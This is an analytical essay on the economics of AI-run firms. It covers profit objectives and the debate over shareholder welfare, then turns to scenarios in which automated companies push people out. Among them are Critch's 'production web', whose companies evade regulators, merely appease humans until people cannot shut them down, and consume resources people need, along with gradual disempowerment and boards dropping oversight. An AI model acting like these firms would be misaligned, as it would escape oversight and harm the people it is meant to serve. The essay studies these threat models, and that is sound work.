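# Economic consequences of AI systems that pursue profit or other firm objectives

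## Firms, profit and what changes when AI makes the decisions

A firm buys labour and materials, sells what it makes and leaves the surplus to its owners. People have always made the main decisions in firms. Developers now sell AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and some economists expect companies in which such systems make most decisions on production, prices, hiring and investment. Such a company is an AI-run firm, whoever owns it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how AI-run firms would affect human welfare and the environment. Much of this disagreement stems from an older one about how far a profit-seeking firm serves anyone other than its owners, and whether it reliably serves even them.

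### One factory, automated in steps

An imaginary factory makes ceramic tiles on the edge of a small town. Sixty people work there under a managing director, and the three owners, who all live in the town, each hold a third of the shares. The kilns send smoke over the houses. The firm pays wages, suppliers, lenders and tax out of its revenue. The rest is profit, which the owners can take as dividends or leave in the business.

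Suppose machines and AI agents do all the glazing, firing, packing, customer service and bookkeeping, while the director still sets prices, picks suppliers and decides what to make. The factory no longer pays sixty wages, and who gets that money depends on competition. If rival factories can automate just as cheaply, prices fall and tile buyers get most of it. If few rivals can, the owners keep it as profit, though if only one or two companies supply the AI, they can take much of it through the fees they charge. The former employees share in the gain only as customers or shareholders, or through government payments funded by taxes.

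Then an AI system replaces the director too. It sets prices, signs supply contracts and assigns work to other AI agents. The owners state an objective, such as the highest profit over five years, and keep the power to replace the system. Profit rises by the director's salary minus the cost of computing. The owners have as much formal authority as before, but in practice they depend on reports from the system they supervise.

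Last, the owners hand over investment. The system now decides whether to build a second factory, borrow, or move the firm's money out of tiles altogether, which makes the factory a fully AI-run firm. The owners still have the legal claim to the profit, but the system decides when they receive it, because profit it reinvests is not paid out as dividends. Three owners in one town could meet and overrule the system. Shareholders of a large company mostly hold their shares through funds, and if an AI system also casts the fund's votes, no person between the fund's savers and the company's factories makes any decisions.

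### Why firms pursue profit, and what profit leaves out

The classic defence of profit as a firm's goal is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman wrote that a corporate executive works for the owners, who generally want him to "make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is in effect taxing the shareholders without having been elected to do so. Friedman also doubted that an executive could keep doing this for long, because shareholders would dismiss him, and customers and employees would leave for less scrupulous competitors.

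Parts of this argument assume that people run and staff the firm. Friedman's executive has a conscience and may refuse to work for some companies, or resign, and employees can walk out. The automated tile factory has neither of these checks. Developers train AI systems to refuse certain requests, so something like ethical custom may survive, but its content would depend on design choices at a handful of companies.

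Share value and shareholder welfare can easily diverge, which is a separate problem that predates AI. Share value is the market price of a firm's shares, whereas shareholder welfare covers everything the owners care about, including their health and surroundings. Suppose a filter for the kilns costs $120,000, or $40,000 for each owner, and the smoke does each of them $50,000 worth of harm through illness and discomfort. Installing the filter would make the company worth less but leave every owner $10,000 better off. A manager who maximises share value will not install it unless the law requires it.

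Friedman would have the company pay out the higher profit and let the owners spend it on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for charity, since a shareholder can donate money as well as a company can. They reject it where the same technology produces both the profit and the damage. For example, a filter costs a company far less than it would cost the owners to remove the smoke from the air afterwards. They ask why someone who would spend $100 as a consumer to reduce pollution by $120 would not want a company in which they hold shares to do the same.

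Owners who live far from the smoke may still care about those who breathe it. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, work through a case in which the retailer Costco could stop giving antibiotics to its chickens, at a cost to the company of 120 and a benefit to public health of 180. There are three equal shareholders, and each puts some weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on other people's welfare. A shareholder who votes to stop loses 40. Other people gain 180, minus the 80 that the two fellow shareholders lose. So the shareholder votes to stop if

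−40 + 100*w* > 0, that is, if *w* is above 0.4.

With a hundred equal shareholders, each shareholder's personal loss falls to 1.2 and the net gain to others is 61.2, so a weight of about 0.02 on that gain is enough. In a widely held company, even shareholders who are only slightly public-spirited would therefore vote for the better outcome if asked.

Companies seldom ask shareholders whether they want anything besides financial returns, and when they do, the answer is usually not binding. Directors have wide discretion, scattered shareholders struggle to replace them, and the big fund managers have largely promised their clients financial returns. US pension law also favors financial returns, because the Supreme Court reads the "benefits" that a pension trustee must provide as financial ones. Shareholders do sometimes vote for other goals. In 2021, 81% of the shareholders of the chemical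 company DuPont backed a proposal that it disclose how much plastic it releases. Hart and Zingales also cite evidence that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones, as one would expect if owners with real control want more than money.

This matters for automation because an AI system needs a target that somebody can write down. Share price and profit are easier to measure than an owner's health or moral concerns. If profit is the target, it becomes a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Human managers also work to proxies, but they consider some of what the target omits, out of habit or embarrassment or because they live in the town where the firm operates.

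Writing down a profit target also does not guarantee that an AI system will pursue what its owners intended. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, who cannot foresee every case. One of their example instructions, "make $1 million on a retail web platform", leaves almost all of the means unspecified. They also conclude that because the inner workings of machine-learning systems are obscure, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The tile factory's owners therefore face one gap between their own welfare and the profit target, and another between that target and what the trained system actually pursues.

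### Where profit and the general good coincide

Economic theory is quite exact about when the pursuit of profit needs no correction. The First Welfare Theorem concerns an economy in equilibrium, where supply equals demand in every market. Under its conditions, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are strict:

- Every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices.
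- A market exists for everything people care about, including goods delivered in the future or only if some event occurs.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- There are no externalities, that is, costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. The tile factory's smoke is one.

In such an economy, a firm that raises its share value makes its shareholders richer and leaves everybody else unaffected, so even shareholders who care about other people favour raising it. Share value then measures the firm's whole contribution to society, because if the firm vanished, its owners would lose exactly that amount and nobody else would be affected. Hart and Zingales think that market power and missing markets only slightly weaken shareholders' agreement on this goal, although both can make the outcome inefficient for society. They think that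 externalities defeat the whole argument for it. A Pigouvian tax, which is equal to the harm, would restore the argument if governments set it correctly. For damage that crosses borders, that requires many governments to act together.

The theorem also does not address how wealth is distributed. An economy in which one person owns everything can meet its standard of efficiency, because giving anything to the others would leave that person with less. This has mattered less than it might have because nearly everyone has had labour to sell. If AI makes most labour cheap, an efficient market could leave people who own no capital with very little, even if every condition of the theorem held.

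Automation may weaken the conditions themselves. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf. These agents would make searching and comparing easier but would sometimes misjudge what their users want. In a large market, such errors cancel out and do not affect prices if they are independent and average to zero. But if millions of shoppers rely on agents with the same bias towards one marketplace, the errors do not cancel out, and prices stop reflecting what people want.

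### What would be different about an AI-run firm

A company can hire only so many good managers, but it could copy an AI manager as often as its computers allow. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every piece of code, conduct every negotiation and pass what they learned back to a central system. The company could also duplicate successful teams, and it could develop strategy faster by buying enough computing for millions of hours' worth of planning. Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and the essay is best read as a sketch of what copying makes possible.

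*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes an early, modest example of this sort of central control. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples, and the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan.

AI could make monitoring much cheaper for firms, which spend heavily on supervisors, audits and bonuses because employees have aims of their own. Hadfield and Koh note that designers could in theory give AI agents no reason to shirk, which would make much of this spending unnecessary. Dwarkesh Patel expects the conflict between manager and employee to disappear among copies of one mind, but to reappear in a worse form between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. His first claim needs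 more support than he gives it, because copies that agree with each other can still all share a slightly wrong objective from the original. Copies also share ordinary mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh point to the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse and which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes.

AI might also change the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because using a market is costly, because somebody has to find a supplier, haggle, write the contract and check the delivery. A company does a task itself when that costs less than buying it in. AI lowers both costs. The tile factory could have copies of its system learn glaze chemistry, then make its own glaze. Or it could keep buying glaze and have an agent collect quotes from five hundred makers and test every shipment. In *The Coasean Singularity?*,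 Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues stress how far agents could cut the costs of using markets, and expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy.

Hadfield and Koh give further reasons why firms might grow. Slow communication and the need for supervision limit the size of human organisations, but neither obviously limits AI. A firm's AI agents also generate training data as they work, so the biggest producer may improve fastest. In one model they describe, falling organisational costs cause the economy to shift quite suddenly from many specialised companies to a few that operate across many industries.

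Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the same tendency a formula. Imagine a headquarters with *N* local managers. Let *m* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a local manager's effort, *a* the share of the ordinary return that the manager could earn alone, and *K* the number of sites whose affairs headquarters can keep track of. Once local knowledge can travel to the centre, central ownership is certain to create more value if

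*m* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten shops, *a* = 0.2, and a headquarters that can follow only two shops, coordination would have to multiply returns more than sixfold. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, a factor of 1.25 is enough. The model assumes that the shops are alike and that coordination helps each of them equally, so it indicates the direction of change but can't forecast how large firms will get. The two economists also list forces that limit centralisation, including rare situations in which people still have better judgment, competition law, and a public preference for human judges and pilots.

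Even a very large AI-run firm would need some outside measure of success. Dwarkesh Patel, borrowing the point from the writer Gwern Branwen, says profit and loss supply it. In his view, internal planning may be fast, but it drifts away from what customers want unless the market corrects it. One of the main disputes is whether that correction would be strong enough.

### Obstacles, and how far firms have gone

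The economist Kevin Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects the effects of AI agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years. He ranks five challenges from easiest to hardest. The first two are technical: a firm must explain the task to the agent and make sure that the agent tries to do it. Then the plan has to work when other people and agents respond to it, the agent has to get information from colleagues who may prefer to hide it, and partners, customers and regulators have to permit the plan. He asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can fully understand, and whether the signer should be liable for it.

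He compares this with farming in 1885. A farmer then could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a motor car on the road to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which first required new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Rapid technical progress since he wrote does not refute the argument, because it does not depend on AI being weak, but it does depend on existing companies being the ones that adapt. A new firm built around AI has no established practices to change, though it still needs customers, permits and a bank account.

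Surveys from 2026 are consistent with wide use of AI but little delegation to it. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same Census survey, puts the share at 18% of firms, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight, and finds that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries that found a higher share, 69%, using some form of AI. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week on average, and more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years.

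In Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 40% said they let AI carry out decisions or actions without human approval to at least a moderate degree, and 23% said it was unclear who is responsible for a bad outcome. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and respondents may have interpreted "moderate" differently. Among workers who use AI at small American businesses, only 6% use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

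So the typical business is still partway through the tile factory's first step. Some have begun the second, and developers have tested it by letting AI agents run small shops. Businesses have so far used AI mostly for advice on investment. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among AI-using alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, the share who use it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. In Deloitte's survey *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most AI agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with humans overseeing them.

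### Three views of what would follow

One view is that competition among AI-run firms would push people out. A firm that keeps humans involved in its decisions, or spends resources on human needs, would lose ground to one that doesn't, and automated companies might end up trading mainly with one another, as in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's scenario of a "production web". A second view is that owners and markets would keep AI-run firms useful to people. Firms need customers, owners can replace a system that fails them, and market discipline, the tendency of prices, customers and investors to penalise waste, would weed out AI systems that pursue ends of their own. A third view, between these, is that AI would increase the harm from pollution, monopoly and collusion that already occurs when people run firms.

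Evidence can at least narrow the disagreements between these views. The first view is much weaker if prices and competition reliably remove AI systems that divert resources to their own purposes, but not if they remove only the systems that do so clumsily. It also matters how AI agents behave when told to make a profit, including whether they lie or fix prices, and how much land, energy and clean air automated production would take from people who need them. Wealth might not protect even shareholders, since the tile factory's owners breathe the same air as everyone else in town. People without shares would have to rely on laws and public institutions, and the views differ on whether these could adapt quickly enough.

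## The view that competition among AI-run firms would push people out

On the most pessimistic of the three views, AI-run firms could eventually stop serving people, so that the tile factory would lose its human customers as well as its human managers. Proponents expect each step of automation to be profitable for the company that takes it, and the steps together to produce an economy that grows while supplying people with less and less. The idea began as a blog post in 2016. AI researchers then developed it into a set of stories, and later into an economic argument about why markets serve people at all. No version starts with an AI system rebelling against its owners.

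### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants that profit for their own purposes.

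Now suppose the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits, so a profit-seeking board approves it. Then an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund buys the shares, and the company switches from supplying family cars to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies, which sell to other automated companies. Mines, railways and factories multiply, and the growth figures look as healthy as today's. Alexander calls this an ascended economy, in which economic activity has gradually lost all connection to human control.

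Besides the familiar factory robots, an ascended economy needs automated governance and investment, and in 2016 Alexander saw early forms of both. One was the DAO, a leaderless investment fund that allocated money according to its members' votes. Other groups were trying to pick investments by machine learning. A programmer who combined the two could create a fund that takes in savings and pays out returns with no person in between. Such a fund might well outcompete human managers because it would avoid their large fees.

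Production could continue without human customers if, for example, one company made mining robots from steel and another used those robots to produce steel. Each would sell for money, but would also accept the other's product as payment when the price was low enough. The two companies could keep expanding as long as there was ore to mine, whether or not people wanted steel or robots.

Alexander himself found it hard to see how such a loop would arise. The first companies have to sell to people because there are no other customers yet. The next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain ends in something a person wants. Ownership works the same way, since a human investor put in the first money, even if many companies now hold shares in one another. Nobody has a reason to finance a steel-and-robot loop, because no one wants one for its own sake.

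The remaining possibility is accident, and here Alexander worries mainly about a long chain of companies in which each layer serves the next slightly wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of what each layer does is useless to the layer it supplies. After a hundred layers, only about 37% of the effort would still benefit the people at the end. His real example is a plan to float platforms in the Atlantic, halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross. But the calculation holds only if the losses compound and nobody along the chain notices them. Holders of the second view rely heavily on the fact that a company normally stops paying for goods when it receives the wrong ones.

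Alexander worried more about control than about closed loops. He thought governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and that this would be a really good outcome for a time. But companies already look for loopholes in the rules that restrain them, and automated ones would have no scruples except those programmed into them. He sketched a ride-hailing app that takes a small cut of each fare in bitcoin and pays it to anyone who supplies computing power. Even if a government arrested the programmer, the app would keep running. Regulating companies would then depend on solving the harder problem of giving AI systems human values.

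"I don't think the future will be like this," he wrote. He expected superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy could form around it.

### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea into a detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with rival technology companies selling management software that reads a business's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at all levels, including some chief executives.

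Competition then pushes the remaining companies to automate, because those that keep slower human decision-making fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly deal with one another. A small economy forms among companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with workshops that can build almost anything if they have a site, electricity, materials and a few 3D printers. Together, these companies form the production web, which makes everything it needs to keep operating. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, the workers at most companies in the web have all left with generous retirement packages.

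At this point in the story, nearly everyone has gained, because the web sells people abundant goods at very low prices. Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible in its industry, but its true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for good business results in the early years. In a later version of the story, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), the companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. In both versions, the companies follow a proxy objective that matched human needs well enough under the conditions in which it developed.

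Regulators then lose track of the web's companies, which find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, leaving auditors no trail of ordinary payments to follow. Courts can do little, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, a test of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and in this scenario consumer goods are cheaper than ever.

In the story, the companies still have boards of directors, but the directors cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A company that serves people supplies food because people want it, while one that appeases them does so because hungry people could still shut down its factories. As long as people have that power, both companies ship the same food at the same price, so a director cannot tell from sales figures or contented customers which kind she oversees. The difference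 shows only once people can no longer threaten the company, and by then its facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web of companies uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

Critch and Russell leave the outcome more open. At best, people agree to shut down the web of automated companies and live through decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies, or die before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on these companies to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

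### Why Critch tells the story several times

Critch retells the story with the roles rearranged. In the engineering-first version, the first product is a coding assistant. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, companies use the assistant to build negotiating software, and automated management comes last. In another version, some banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But a few countries relax the rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find that a shutdown would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

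All these versions end the same way, and Critch means them to show that the ending does not depend on who does what. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one in which many people, companies or machines tend to reach the same result even if somebody interferes with one of them, and no matter which of them carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives.

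Competition keeps this process going because it favours faster production and eliminates slower production, whether the slow part is a manager, an engineer or a bank. If one company makes its AI system safe, or a court closes that company, its rivals take over its business and the trend continues. It may be easier to change the rules of competition than to restrain a single firm. Critch wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people, and he wants societies to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He does not consider all such processes bad, and he supports a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions.

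He also describes a faster version, in which things go wrong in little more than a year. Software organisations bargain with human companies by email, earn digital currency and buy stakes in property firms. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and almost everybody is delighted. Three of the organisations then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. If the story is at all realistic, public satisfaction is poor evidence that AI-run firms are safe.

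The retellings change who acts and in what order, but competition is equally fierce in all of them. They make it plausible that the order of events would not matter if competition were that strong, but they don't show that it is. One reader, who ranked the post among the most important on AI risk, thought this was its weakest point, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. A second reader thought AI systems with goals of their own were the bigger danger, an opinion close to that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

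### Robots as customers

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a dated timeline for a related scenario. The paper classifies ways AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it, and in this scenario nobody does. By 2026 many industries in the scenario routinely use language models for business correspondence. From 2027 humanoid robots become common assistants, make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities, and form friendships with people. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are conscious, and some jurisdictions then grant certain robots the same rights as people.

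In this scenario, unionised robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, pledging to donate their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon outperform people at almost every remaining job and become the world's main buyers as well as its main producers. Because they have incomes and legal rights, the robots can be customers themselves, which provides the source of demand independent of humans that Alexander could not find.

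Stock market indices then stop tracking human prosperity. An index tracks the market value of listed companies, which depends on expected profits, whether the customers are people or machines. Suppose the companies in an index earn a profit of 10% on their sales, and sell goods worth 90 to people and 10 to machines. Some years later they sell 40 to people and 260 to machines. Profits have tripled, from 10 to 30, and the index has probably risen about as much, but people are buying less than half of what they bought before. In the scenario, people also become a minority of voters, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

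Critch and Tsimerman say these events are "not presented as inevitable". The early dates already look too soon, given that at most a fifth of American businesses used AI in early 2026, but a delay of some years would not weaken the argument much. The step in which robots gain legal rights is more doubtful, because competition between manufacturers can make robots cheap, but only legislatures and courts can give them incomes and votes. The scenario also needs robots to spend heavily on themselves or on other machines, since robots that gave their earnings to charities for people would not add much non-human demand.

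### Why economies have served people so far

The fourth argument is a general one, without characters or dates. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures have on the whole been good to people. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, acknowledges wars and pollution in its summary, *Gradual disempowerment*, but notes that humanity has grown in number, become richer and come to live longer. Kulveit and colleagues think this has lasted only because these institutions could not thrive without human participation.

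People take part in the economy through their work and their spending. Suppose the sixty employees of the tile factory each earned $40,000 a year. The owners had to offer pay and conditions good enough to keep them, and their combined $2.4 million a year gave local shops a reason to stock what their households wanted. Neither the owners nor the shopkeepers needed to care about the employees to have these incentives. After automation, the same money goes to the owners, the tile buyers and the supplier of the AI. If they spend it on holidays or reinvest it in computing, the economy produces more of those things, and the sixty households have less influence over what it produces.

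People also provide savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats productive work and savings as the two economic roles of human labour. A heavily automated economy may still need workers' savings to pay for its next machines. The paper models "breakaway", the point at which automation generates enough resources to sustain its own development without those savings. For example, suppose machines worth $100 earn $12 a year. If $5 goes on replacing worn-out equipment and the owners consume $4, the remaining $3 can buy new machines, and the stock grows by 3% a year even if workers save nothing. Breakaway need not harm anyone, since owners could still spend more on themselves or pay more tax. But it would remove one more economic reason to keep workers solvent.

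*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence as these forms of dependence disappear, and it does not feel like a loss at first. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm installs AI traders and beats its human competitors, which encourages them to do the same. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. The directors still have all their legal powers, but using them against the systems' advice has become very expensive. This can happen even when AI systems do exactly as their users ask, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They add that rich automated companies would also influence politics and culture, making it harder to use either to protect people.

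One reply is that companies serve whoever has money, and people can have money without working, as pensioners who live on dividends do. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) takes purchases as the guide to what a fully automated economy should produce. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but whether companies serve people would then depend on who owns shares or receives benefits. Employees can also strike or resign, which has given them leverage over owners and governments that recipients of benefits lack. The strongest part of the gradual disempowerment argument is therefore about bargaining power, and it would hold even if total consumer spending stayed high.

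Evidence from the past is ambiguous. Economists long treated the labour share, the share of national income that goes to workers, as roughly constant. According to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the American labour share has fallen by about 19% from its 1960 peak, first because of globalisation and automation and later because of the rise of "superstar" firms. Companies kept making products for ordinary households throughout, so a moderate fall in the share does not by itself push people out of the economy. But the argument concerns a labour share near zero, which no country has experienced.

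### What the four arguments assume

The arguments share a handful of premises, and their holders do not put equal weight on all of them.

| Premise | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will manage, produce and invest more cheaply or quickly than people | Prediction | People still approve the most important decisions |
| Companies that keep people in these roles will lose to those that do not | Prediction, disputed | Inefficient companies can survive for years |
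| Automated companies can grow by supplying one another, with little human spending | Disputed, even by Alexander | Supply chains and share ownership begin with people |
| Companies pursue goals that only roughly match human welfare, and the mismatch matters more as people lose influence | Prediction, disputed | Owners and customers may correct the mismatch |
| People will not agree to stop the process in time | Prediction, disputed | Almost nobody with power wants extinction |
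| Particular dates, industries and currencies, the order of events, and robots with legal rights | Illustration | The stories vary many of these details |

Opinions differ on how likely the whole sequence is. In the discussion under his essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch confirms that he sees a 35% chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first highly capable AI systems, and a further 50% chance that it dies out by 2050 because industries stop serving people. He blames that 50% partly on "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement, so by 2024 he no longer saw competition as the only cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. 80,000 Hours feels "very uncertain"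 about the odds. None of these estimates comes from a testable model, and they are best read as expressions of how worried each source is.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a San Francisco start-up bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents in charge. One business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's is still about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. During a routine website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. The network later changed its own rules and added an agent to settle such disputes. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. This arrangement is close to Critch's opening step, but three businesses with no human-run counterparts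 for comparison cannot show that AI-managed firms outcompete human-managed ones.

Competition could then remove human-run companies slowly or suddenly, depending on the make-up of the industry. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), some industries consist of firms that mix people and machines, and those firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In industries already divided into human-only and machine-only firms, the human-only firms can survive until machine production becomes slightly cheaper, and then disappear all at once. In one of the model's cases, AI progress first raises the value of human coordinators, because firms grow larger, and later lowers it. Steady employment and rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe. In the model, however, the cheaper producer wins, which Critch's critic doubted.

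Takshashila's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026) describes x402, part of the first infrastructure for trade between machines. This payment protocol lets AI agents buy data and other digital services without a person approving each purchase, which removes the delay that drives the companies in Critch's scenario away from human-run banks. The trade still depends on people, because a person or a human-owned company funds the agent and wants something from the purchase. Fast payment between machines is compatible with an economy that serves people well. The worrying sign would be a growing share of output that no person uses, even indirectly, which ordinary sales figures do not measure.

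A mismatch between companies' goals and human welfare is most dangerous if nobody can detect it, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why people might become less able to do so. People learn to check expert work by first doing the routine parts of it. Companies that automate those entry-level jobs save money now but later run short of people who can tell good AI work from bad. Without shared ways to check AI work and proper pricing of liability, the market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy" with explosive growth in measured activity but little human control. Critch's bewildered directors would then result from ordinary cost-cutting. The same paper suggests that AI-generated practice could train people faster than the old apprenticeships did, so the decline is avoidable.

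The most direct objection is to the assumption that people would fail to stop the process. A commenter on Critch's 2024 essay points out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would be willing to act, so the obstacle would be agreeing on what was happening and what to do about it, and AI could help with both. The objection is strong if the danger becomes obvious while people can still shut factories down, but weaker against the production web, where companies keep supplying cheap goods until people can no longer shut them down.

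## The view that owners and markets would keep AI-run firms working for people

Critch never explains in his production web story how the companies' shareholders lose their money, and the second view starts from that gap. The automated tile factory still belongs to three people in a town. If the AI system running it does what they want, it can cut costs as much as any rival and still pay them the profits. Most defenders of this view accept that machines will do the work and make most of the decisions, and some would welcome it. But they deny that this alone takes ownership or income away from people.

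### Where the money would stop

Paul Christiano made this case to Critch in the comments on the 2021 post. In his argument, an AI system is aligned if it really tries to do what its owner wants. An aligned system at the tile factory would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as they do. In Critch's story, companies like this keep building factories while the drinking water runs out. Christiano asked him at which decision an aligned system would first act against its shareholders. A company can expand for decades because expansion will pay its owners later. But if clean water became scarce, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it for the owners as it does to secure electricity for the kilns.

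He also asked why the automated chief executive would keep quiet if competition were pushing every company towards a result that no owner wanted. An aligned chief executive would want to avoid that result too, and could explain the danger to the board and ask for help in reaching a deal with other companies.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero, although one raised to the same power is still one. A system that is very slightly misaligned could therefore end up far from its owners' wishes after many decisions. As with Alexander's chain of suppliers, this holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them.

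Critch described how competition could lead owners to give up control of AI-run companies. At first, the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors. The boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

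Christiano thought that Critch had simply described a misaligned system, since alignment research tries to prevent systems from keeping an owner content from month to month while drifting away from what the owner wants. Another commenter traced the disagreement to how much work the meetings would take. If a few people can check the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the board is giving up its safeguard for a small gain in speed. If a proper check takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned from the start.

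Christiano thinks commercial incentives may not be enough to make companies build safe, aligned systems, because owners may be fairly happy with a flawed one that seems to do good work, pleases the board and passes the best audits people can devise. He argues only that if each system does serve its owner, competition between companies does not explain how the owners end up with nothing.

The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments could make the bargain that boards could not. On his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two fifths of world output, so only a handful of parties would have to agree. These governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers did not lie to them, their leaders would know that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance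 that rival cultures would give up control step by step this century until humanity died out, though he gave much higher odds in 2024. Shulman's argument is strong against a visible threat to everyone's life, but weaker against a slow loss of influence that leaves leaders alive and rich.

### What supporting people would cost

Even if every AI system obeys its owner, competition might favour owners who spend nothing on themselves or anyone else. A company that pays no dividends can build more factories, so over time, owners who care only about growth could come to own nearly everything.

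Christiano replied that supporting people takes too few resources for this to matter, and cited a thought experiment by Shulman. Two civilisations start settling space at about the same time. One cares only about expanding, and the other wants to fill planets with happy people. The second can expand almost as fast if it waits to populate the planets until it has claimed all the territory it can reach. Its probes need only carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth, or a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years.

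People cannot put off eating until the economy stops growing, so it is more useful to compare owners who spend different fractions of their returns. Suppose three owners start with equal wealth and earn 30% a year, far more than stocks normally return today.

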